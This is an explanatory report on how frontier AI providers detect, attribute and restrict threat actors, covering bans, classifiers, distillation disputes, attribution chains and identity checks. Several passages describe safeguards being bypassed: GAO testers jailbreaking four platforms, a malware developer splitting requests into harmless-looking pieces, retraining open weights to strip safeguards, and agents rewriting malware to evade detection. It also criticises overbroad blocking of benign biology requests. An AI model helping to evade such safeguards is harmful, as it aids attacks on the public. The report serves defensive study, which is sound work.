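# Restricting access to frontier AI for identified threat actors

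## Who the threat actors are and where access can be cut

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Restricting access to them means finding threat actors and ending or narrowing their use of the models. A threat actor is a person, group, company or state body that deliberately uses, or tries to use, an AI model to cause harm or take something without permission. The companies that run the models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), do most of this finding and restricting. Governments contribute intelligence and sometimes order restrictions.

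In an early public example from 14 February 2024, OpenAI closed the accounts of five groups, two of which it and its partner Microsoft linked to China, and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI acted on information from Microsoft, which was then tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state groups, through the servers and online identities they used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reported that the groups had mostly translated texts, looked up public information and done basic coding, and that GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental" help with hacking beyond what existing tools gave. OpenAI also conceded that it would not stop every such case. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reported no particularly novel attacks and set out four principles for the company: act against threat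 actors on its own services, warn other providers when it saw them elsewhere, exchange information with the industry, and tell the public what it had done.

The finding about limited help is now dated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps with little supervision) carried out or coordinated the attack, while humans chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they are a poor guide to how common such misuse is, but they do show how much more a threat actor can now lose when a provider closes its account.

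### Hosted and open-weight models

A company can shut one user out of a model only if the company runs that model itself. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and customers use it through a website or app, or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API). Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the developer of a hosted model can update safety filters, monitor patterns of use, revoke a customer's access or shut the whole system down.

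Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produced and that determine the model's answers. Whoever has the file can run it, alter it and pass it on without the developer seeing any of this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release. Safeguards inside the model do not last long either, because users can remove them by further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

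Banned actors who turn to open-weight models face two practical limits. First, the largest of these models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the risk at the frontier. Actors who lack the hardware have to rent it or use a copy hosted by a company, which can close their account, though they can then look for another host. Second, open models are less capable. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. A banned user loses that lead and the convenience of a hosted service, but may lose little else.

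Ending open releases would have drawbacks. Defenders run open-weight models on their own machines to find flaws and respond to attacks, hospitals and firms can use them to keep sensitive data on their premises, and researchers can examine the models' internals in ways that no API allows. Tse and colleagues stress these benefits, and one of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese developer Z.AI, has a commercial stake in them.

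Anthropic closed the account of a consultant who had used Claude to engineer a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not affect the surveillance, because the platform ran on local models.

### The kinds of actor

Anthropic's cases show a wide range of actors misusing frontier models, although the cases cover only one company's customers. State-linked groups include foreign spies, police units that watch dissidents, and contractors who do either job. Criminals include data thieves who extort their victims and a studio whose dating apps passed off AI personas as real people. Spyware vendors build surveillance tools to sell to governments. Propagandists include Iranian state institutions, Russian state media staff, and private firms that sell fake public support to politicians. Rival AI developers want the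 model's answers to train their own systems.

These labels overlap, and a provider often cannot tell which one fits. A contractor may work for a ministry, a company that sells to it, or both. Investigators used to distinguish a state service from a lone operator partly by skill, but Anthropic found that this no longer works because AI now supplies much of the skill.

Zhang suggests describing actors by their resources instead: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and the time they are willing to spend. Zhang devised the scheme for safety tests before a model's release, but it also helps to predict how an actor will respond to a ban. An actor with money and infrastructure can get new accounts. One with technical skill can run an open-weight model instead, and a patient one can wait for the next open-weight model. A fraudster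 with none of these resources may give up, while an intelligence service probably has them all.

### Why rival developers are a disputed case

Few people object when a provider bans a spy or an extortionist, but opinion is divided on banning rival developers, because the technique at issue, distillation, is common. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models. Illicit distillation means covertly collecting a model's answers on a large scale, against its provider's terms, to train another model. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of this.

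The US government treats distillation as a security issue. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), the country's signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies, names six Chinese firms, including Z.AI. The agencies judge that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, and they describe it as a threat to American technological leadership. A writer at the law and policy site Just Security argues that what the firms extract may also reach China's armed forces and intelligence services. Anthropic is concerned that its safeguards do not carry over to distilled models. Its researchers found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers it was trained on contain little about those subjects.

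On the other side, Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that "theft" is the wrong word because the distiller never obtains the weights or source code, only the kind of output any customer could get. Distillation often breaches the provider's terms of service, but Sokhansanj considers using false identities and evading cut-offs more serious, and fears that treating answers as property would shield the leading companies from competition. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that the US government is inconsistent because its security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' output just after the Justice Department had defended American companies' training on copyrighted text as fair use. China's Commerce Ministry makes a similar complaint. It calls distillation a neutral, commonly used technique and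 the American allegations groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times.

Later evidence has weakened part of Sokhansanj's case. In July 2026, he saw no sign that distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, and said that such access would change the legal picture. He also doubted that distillation mattered much, since Anthropic had by then counted only 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers. Two months later, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and another Chinese firm, Moonshot AI, had extracted hidden reasoning from Claude, and attributed more than 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, so its account of the damage calls for some caution. The volume of copying also does not show how much it adds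 to dangerous abilities, which Sokhansanj wants a public body to study.

The dispute hardly matters for the provider's first decision, because an account opened under a false identity breaks the rules on either view. It matters for everything after that, because a company has to pursue a breach of contract at its own expense, while a national security threat can justify intelligence support, sanctions and cooperation between companies that competition law would normally prevent.

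### Five places to cut access

Access to a hosted model can be cut at several points, which range in scope from a single request to a national border. At the request level, a classifier (a smaller automated system that labels a request or an answer as harmful or harmless) can block one exchange and leave the account open.

| Where | What the user loses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A single request | One answer | The provider, through classifiers and through refusals it has trained into the model |
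| An account | All use under that account, sometimes under a whole organisation | The provider's investigators and automated enforcement |
| A reseller or cloud platform | Access through an intermediary | The intermediary for its own customers; the model's developer for the intermediary |
| A model's release | A whole model, or its most dangerous abilities | The developer, sometimes after a government has seen the model |
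| A national border | Use from a country, or by foreign nationals | The provider, when it chooses which countries to serve; a government, when it issues an order |

The provider knows most about the individual at the top of the table and least about those at the bottom. An investigator deciding whether to ban an account can read what the user did with it. Traffic from a reseller is harder to judge because the developer may see only the reseller. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that some aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one connection, automatically obscure the data that would identify the user.

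Developers decide whether and how widely to release a model before it has any users to assess. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public because of the model's hacking abilities and gave access to selected organisations instead. OpenAI similarly released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, partly because it feared the model would be used for disinformation.

Restrictions at the border use nationality or location as a proxy for conduct. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and it can require proof of identity from accounts that seem to operate there. Governments can impose much broader restrictions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company cut off every customer to comply.

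That episode prompted a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for people who are denied access. Each company mostly answers these questions for itself, as they arise. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators published powers to examine models, while a US executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government previews of new models, with a classified threshold for which models qualify.

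### Four aims and two errors

People often judge a ban's success against different aims. The most ambitious aim is to deny the actor the capability altogether. Anthropic came close with Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, which gave up trying to extract hacking skills from the Fable model after safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Moving to another account, provider or model in this way is called displacement, and because of it, one company can rarely deny an actor the capability on its own.

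A more modest aim is to delay the actor. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it tied to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, the traffic soon shifted to a second pool, so the ban caused little delay. It may still have served a separate aim by raising the actor's costs, since someone had to create and pay for those accounts and keep a reserve ready.

The remaining aim, learning about the actor, conflicts with the other three. OpenAI argued in 2024 that the methods of the most sophisticated users show what others may try later. But a provider that bans an actor at the first sign of trouble learns little, and watching for longer may let the harm continue.

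A provider can also err by missing a threat actor or by excluding an innocent user, which is a false positive. Stricter rules usually reduce the first error and increase the second. Because threat actors are rare, even a low false positive rate can flag far more innocent users than threat actors. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has a million users and 100 of them are threat actors. A detector that catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent users will flag about 1,000 innocent people, so more than nine in ten of the users it flags will have done nothing wrong.

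Affiliation is an equally imprecise guide to who is a threat. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some of the rest could have served weapons as well as medicine, and Anthropic could not always tell which from the conversations. In one case, a user asked for help with a grant application for research that involved altering the chikungunya virus at a military institute. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

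The more a user stands to lose, the more certain a provider should be before cutting access. Wrongly blocking a request delays someone by a few minutes, but wrongly closing an account can halt a business, and an order to cut access at the border can halt thousands of businesses at once.

Restricting access starts with detecting suspicious activity and judging who is behind it. The provider then chooses a restriction and tries to keep the excluded user from returning through resellers or stolen accounts. It also has to assess whether the restriction reduced harm, given that the user may be able to switch to another model. Its findings may help other AI companies, as well as police and intelligence agencies, which often have information the provider lacks. Governments may also issue their own legal orders. People who lose access need to know why and have a way to object.

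## Detecting misuse and working out who is behind it

A provider sees accounts and the text that passes through them. To connect these to a named threat actor, it screens requests as they arrive, searches weeks of past use for patterns, links accounts that seem to belong together, follows up tips from outsiders, and has people investigate the remaining cases. Most users flagged by the first screening are likely to be innocent, and the account used in an attack sometimes belongs to one of the victims.

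### Screening requests as they arrive

Classifiers can score each exchange, and the provider sets one threshold for blocking it and a lower one for sending it to a reviewer.

A block can also lead to an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked the request for help with the chikungunya grant application. Nothing harmful had got through, but the military institute in the application worried the reviewers, so they investigated further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve.

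The same classifier let through most of the work of two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins. Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these researchers were working on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone cannot both allow the benefits of this work and prevent the harm, because it cannot reliably detect the user's intent.

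Other misuse escapes detection because no single exchange looks wrong. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards were less effective when the developer broke the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. On the fake dating apps, Claude's personas handled roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any single exchange.

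In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested the screening on the four most used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a home-made bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled the results A to D, so readers cannot tell which platform produced which result.

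All four platforms produced information that someone could use to carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. In every test, the safeguards refused requests, removed text or suspended accounts, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques. The investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. None of the information was new, but according to GAO, assembling it without the platforms would have taken weeks or months.

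ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that the investigators tested each platform only once. The tests show that all four platforms could fail, but not how often, and the companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards. The speed of the tests matters more for detection. A provider that investigates an account a week later can still break up a month-long hacking campaign, but it is too late to keep a plan from someone who needed only one and got it the same day.

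### Why defenders look like attackers

Stricter filters would probably have stopped more of GAO's prompts, but they would also stop more people with good reasons for asking. In computer security, those people ask for much the same things as criminals do. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. The testers scan for openings, write code to exploit them and try to move from one machine to the next, as an intruder would. The difference is that testers have the owner's permission, which the conversation may not mention and an intruder can falsely claim to have.

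The same person can do both legitimate security research and criminal hacking. Anthropic found a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to leak it, who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws. The rewards came from two of the companies the attacker had broken into and extorted.

In a separate overview of malicious use, GAO states that generative AI "cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions or use". *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026), from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, reports a test of three platforms and judges, with moderate confidence, that providers are unlikely to make their models much safer while keeping them fully useful to legitimate users. That may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that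 every user gets the same model. A provider can verify a defender's identity and purpose, then allow that person requests it would refuse from unverified users.

### False alarms when threat actors are rare

Because threat actors are rare, adding a second test makes a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 100 million users, including 1,000 threat actors. The first test catches 99% of the threat actors and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The second test, applied only to the users the first one flagged, catches 90% of the threat actors among them and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent users.

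| Stage | Threat actors | Innocent users | Threat actors as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the first test | 990 | about 100,000 | about 1% |
| After both tests | 891 | about 1,000 | about 47% |

A provider that banned users automatically after the first test would close about 100 innocent accounts for every threat actor it stopped. If it waited for both tests, slightly more than half of its bans would still be wrong. The provider therefore needs further evidence before closing an account, which usually means a person has to review the case.

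The second test makes that review feasible. At ten minutes per account, reviewers would need about 17,000 hours to check everyone flagged by the first test, but only about 315 hours to check those flagged by both. A third test as good as the second would reduce the number of innocent accounts flagged to about 10, but it would also miss more threat actors, leaving only about 802 of the original 1,000 flagged.

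These figures assume that the tests are independent, meaning that an innocent user flagged by the first is no more likely than any other innocent user to be flagged by the second. Two classifiers run on the same conversation will often make the same mistake, such as flagging a virologist for using technical vocabulary. If the second test wrongly flagged 20% of the innocent users who reached it, about 20,000 of them would still be flagged, and only about 4% of the users flagged by both tests would be threat actors. A second test is more useful when it relies on a different kind of evidence from the first, such as how the user paid or connected.

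Narrowing the search first also helps. If a tip or a shared server led investigators to 10,000 accounts that included all 1,000 threat actors, the first test alone would correctly flag 990 of the threat actors and wrongly flag only 9 other accounts. An automatic ban could be reasonable in such a group, even though it would be reckless across the whole service.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation for Claude with real numbers. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic's September 2026 threat report has no broader figures on how much misuse the company detects. Outsiders would need those figures and a count of false positives to judge how accurate its bans are.

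### Linking accounts and finding the operator

Analysts can find much of the evidence that a single request lacks by looking at weeks of activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, from February 2026, describes three campaigns in which the volume, structure and focus of the prompts all differed from normal use. Someone running a fake-news operation in Bangladesh also followed a regular pattern, using a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic banned the accounts and built detectors around these habits because it expected the operator to return under new names.

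Habits can be misleading evidence, though. An operator in Kenya ordered political posts in batches of exactly 50, and used the same template word for word to advertise shops. A detector that recognised only the format might flag any marketing agency that works similarly.

Investigators work out which accounts belong together by comparing technical traces, such as network addresses, the servers behind an operation, and request metadata (information that accompanies a request, such as its arrival time). According to National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction*, Anthropic used these kinds of traces to attribute the February campaigns to particular laboratories, in some cases with confirmation from other companies that had seen similar activity.

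Evidence from outside the provider's service can be just as useful. Anthropic tied about 70 seemingly independent news sites to a single account because they shared the same hosting arrangement. It traced the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Another sign that the sites were connected was that in September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

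Each of these traces can also link unrelated people. Anthropic found two Chinese surveillance operations using the same exit point of a commercial virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides where a customer is connecting from. Many unrelated customers can share an exit point, so this is weak evidence by itself that the operations were connected. Relays make it even harder to tell who is behind a request, because they forward many customers' requests through accounts they control. One account used to draft a grant application for poxvirus research was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some accounts in the pools that Anthropic tied to Alibaba were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

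Most of the accounts correctly linked to a threat actor may be harmless. Anthropic identified nine accounts belonging to a Russian freelance team that was developing software for attack drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Anyone who judged the team by a random sample of its accounts would probably have missed the drone software.

Anthropic began investigating two of the nine influence operations in its September report after receiving tips. The research project All Eyes on Wagner pointed the company to a Russian operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted it to the Kenyan posts. Anthropic can see someone using Claude to write propaganda but not where the text goes afterwards, so it relies on journalists, researchers and other platforms to find out. All Eyes on Wagner also independently confirmed who was involved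 in the radio operation.

Human investigators then read the conversations and weigh what the users reveal about themselves. Staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their locations, but repeatedly named their employers and roles in conversation. Anthropic checked these statements against public sources and the official branding on documents the staff had produced with Claude.

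Users also lie about who they are. One claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but Anthropic judged that they were associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer and were preparing a proposal for the Chinese navy. What users say about themselves is usually better evidence when it exposes them than when it would make their request look legitimate.

This kind of investigation intrudes on customers' privacy, and most of the people whose conversations a reviewer opens may be innocent. It is also not always possible, because some customers' contracts prevent the provider from keeping their conversations.

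### Lessons from 832 banned accounts

Studying banned accounts helps a provider decide what to look for next. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected these from a larger number of banned accounts for having enough detail to reconstruct the users' methods. They summarised each account's activity and matched the methods to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, from scouting a target to damaging it.

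Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the accounts (67.3%) used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving through a network after breaking into it.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. With addition, someone who writes malware but has no known victim still gets a score, as does a beginner who produces a dangerous exploit by accident. This makes sense for deciding which cases to look at first, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whom to ban, because a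 user can score points without meaning any harm.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think that attackers are moving on to more dangerous work, and changes in the techniques they use partly support this. Searching for valid accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common, while phishing, which tricks people into giving access, became 8.6% less common. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their risk score also uses Anthropic's safety classifiers, so changes to those could have affected it too.

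The study covers only accounts whose owners Anthropic had caught, and its need for detail probably favoured people who did a lot of their work with Claude. Threat actors who escaped notice may behave differently. The study cannot show how common malicious hacking is among all users, or whether the attacks succeeded. It also has no comparison group of legitimate security workers, so it cannot show how many of them use the same techniques and might look just as suspicious.

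Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, a finding that is harder to explain away. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and what was left, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. According to Anthropic, the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

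Counting techniques does not identify the most dangerous actors either. A state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing ways to detect this kind of long, autonomous operation.

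### From the operator to a state

Because AI now supplies much of the skill, an attack on dozens of organisations no longer suggests a large team with a state's budget. Anthropic found a single French-speaking hacktivist who had gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets. A group that included two undergraduates at a Chinese university targeted roughly fifty organisations and found more than a dozen possible new security flaws in a single month.

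Investigators therefore have to rely more on what an actor wants. Criminals usually try to sell stolen data or extort its owners, and the hacktivist published the personal details of people connected to a political movement. A spy is more likely to keep the theft secret and return for more data. Even Anthropic has not entirely given up the older reasoning. In the same report, it calls one user's intelligence work "state-grade tradecraft" because of its breadth and sophistication.

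Attribution proceeds in steps, and investigators can be sure of one and unsure of the next.

| Step | Question | What Anthropic concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Account to operator | Do the same people run these accounts? | High confidence that one actor was behind two clusters of accounts used to monitor Chinese dissidents |
| Operator to organisation | Whom do they work for? | Medium confidence that this actor was a contractor with government clients, and not a state body |
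| Organisation to state | Was a government behind it? | High confidence in a link between Emirati officials and a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood; no evidence that a government directed LKM Company |

Uncertainty accumulates with each step. If investigators are 90% sure of each of three steps, assuming that the earlier ones are right, the whole chain has about a 73% chance of being correct. Good evidence at the top of the chain can make up for this. In the Emirati case, the operator's own planning file named the senior officials who were to receive the work.

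Anthropic's most prominent espionage case depends partly on attribution by others. Anthropic calls the actor GTG-20006 (GTG stands for "generative threat group", its label for those who abuse AI). The group used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. One of the operators was a Russian speaker with a known online handle. Anthropic judged that the group's methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, and that its attribution was consistent with public reporting that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard. Martin adds that Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

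"Consistent with" is a cautious phrase, since another Russian-speaking group with the same interests could fit much of the description. But Anthropic had an unusually good view, because it could see the group planning operations as well as carrying them out. Microsoft had also described the same method of stealing data from hotel guests in July 2026. The case is persuasive, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust because they cannot read the conversations.

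GTG-20006 also shows why technical indicators go out of date. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. A provider or defender that knew the group only by its old files would soon lose track of it, because files are easier to change than targets and working habits.

A provider does not need to complete every step before it acts. Anthropic could not attribute the work for the Chinese navy to a specific organisation, but it banned the account because developing weapons and using its services from China both broke its rules. A provider needs much stronger evidence to accuse a government in public, or to ban everyone at an organisation.

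### When the account holder is a victim

Attribution can go wrong at the first step, when a provider assumes the account's owner is the person using it. Software connects to a hosted model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer and determines who pays. Anyone who steals the key can use the model as that customer.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates broke into companies and stole such keys from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic itself. Anthropic reports that an attacker used one of the keys for roughly three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain, probing an online identity service and continuing an attack on a non-profit organisation.

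In the provider's records, this looked like the customer's own activity. If Anthropic had treated the customer as the threat actor, it would have punished a victim and looked for the attacker in the wrong place. Cancelling the stolen key and warning the customer would stop the misuse without closing the customer's business. Anthropic says it banned accounts associated with the attackers and worked with victims to deal with the threat.

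A sudden change in what a customer does, or where its requests come from, can suggest that someone has stolen its key, but attackers can make the change less obvious. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. An investigator then has to separate the attacker's requests from the customer's, and the customer may be the only one who can tell them apart.

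## Choosing the restriction: blocked requests, identity checks, bans and verified access

The restrictions a provider can fairly impose depend on what it knows about a user. It may know that someone is misusing its model but not who they are, or know that a customer's owners are in China without having seen any misuse. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn a user it suspects of breaking the rules, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate the user's access. A provider can also refuse individual requests, ask for identification, turn away whole categories of customer, or withhold a model from the public.

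| Restriction | Evidence it needs | Cost to innocent users | How easily the provider can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a request | A classifier's score for one exchange | A lost answer, again and again for people who work on the subject | At once for a single request; a badly drawn rule lasts until the provider retrains the classifier |
| Send it to a weaker model | The same | A worse answer | The same |
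| Demand an identity check | Signs of a false identity or location, or a request for riskier abilities | Time and privacy; loss of access for people without suitable documents | Easily, but users cannot take back the data they handed over |
| Suspend an account | Grounds to suspect serious misuse | Lost work while the review lasts | Easily, by restoring the account |
| Ban an account | Strong evidence of deliberate misuse by the account's real owner | Loss of the service, and perhaps of a business built on it | Only if someone reopens the case |
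| Ban an organisation | Evidence that the organisation directed or tolerated the misuse | Loss of access for every colleague | With difficulty, because the whole organisation has to regain trust |
| Exclude a region or type of owner | Location or ownership records, with no evidence of misuse | Loss of access for everyone in the category | By changing the policy |
| Withhold a model | Tests of the model, with no evidence about any user | Loss of the model for everyone | By releasing it later |

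### How sure a provider should be

Harsher restrictions need better evidence. Let p be the probability that a user is a threat actor, H the harm that a restriction prevents if the user is one, and C the harm the restriction does to the user if they are not. On average, the restriction does more good than harm when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, that is, when p is greater than C ÷ (C + H).

Suppose a threat actor would do 1,000 units of harm, and let p be the probability that a user is one. Blocking the dangerous requests prevents 900 units and harms an innocent user by 1 unit, so it is worthwhile if p exceeds about 0.1%. A ban would prevent the other 100 units but harm an innocent user by 100 more, so it is worthwhile only if p exceeds 50%. If the blocks were easy to get around and prevented only 100 units, a ban would prevent the remaining 900, and p would need to exceed only 10%. A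 provider with weak filters therefore has reason to ban people on less evidence.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and a company that loses little from a wrongful ban may set C too low. The calculation still explains some choices that look excessive at first, such as blocking nearly every question about biology, because even a tiny probability of catastrophe can justify a block.

### Blocking requests: Claude Fable 5

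On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards the company had applied to date. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 as too risky, the system passed it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that this applied to certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation. For an innocent user, a weaker model's answer is usually better than a refusal.

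Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories. It aims to block all "prohibited use", such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), although many defenders do this work every day. Its classifiers often allow "low-risk dual use", such as listing the services that a network exposes to the internet, but they still block a large fraction of it. They are not supposed to block "benign use", such as debugging or analysing logs, and Anthropic regards any blocks there as probable false positives.

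Many of the harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks fall within a deliberate safety margin. Anthropic set the classifiers to block requests that were probably benign and let through only those that looked very clearly safe. The margin catches some disguised harmful requests. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier may unlock only a harmless answer from inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

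Three days after the launch, the US government restricted both versions because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders cannot judge whether the added protection justifies the extra false alarms.

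Blocking these requests may have achieved little. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Fable 5 now routes these requests to Opus 4.8, which has the same ability. Anthropic considered the technique a minor jailbreak that gave access only to routine defensive work.

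Blocking 99% of attempts is also less reassuring when someone keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic expects the answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker would need. Repeated attempts also leave a pattern in the account's history that investigators can act on. Anthropic thinks making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and it combines classifiers with refusals trained into the model and later analysis of how people used the model.

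The safety margin affected biologists more than programmers. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In the meantime, people asking about their symptoms or laboratory results got answers from a weaker model.

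On 7 August, after rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice and retraining it, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 diverted about 85% fewer biology requests in the company's tests. Anthropic took two months to correct the rule, though each user experienced the rule as a single blocked request. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

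The safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to measure the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests that the safeguards affected. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap does not show exactly how much diversion lowered the pass rate. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.

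### What an identity check proves

Anthropic planned to keep blocking high-risk dual use until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". Both Anthropic and OpenAI give defenders more freedom after checking documents to confirm who they are.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes how OpenAI vets individual applicants. A contractor, Persona, checks a government identity document and runs "know your customer" checks like those banks use. OpenAI also considers other signs of trustworthiness, such as the security of the applicant's device. If the applicant passes, OpenAI knows that a real, named person is connected to the account.

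An identity check does not reveal what the person intends to do. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) states that expanding access responsibly requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. A passport helps only to establish who the user is. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have earned rewards for reporting flaws to companies could have shown a genuine document and a plausible professional record while extorting those companies. An honest employee can also turn to crime after passing the check, and a spy may have a real job at a security firm.

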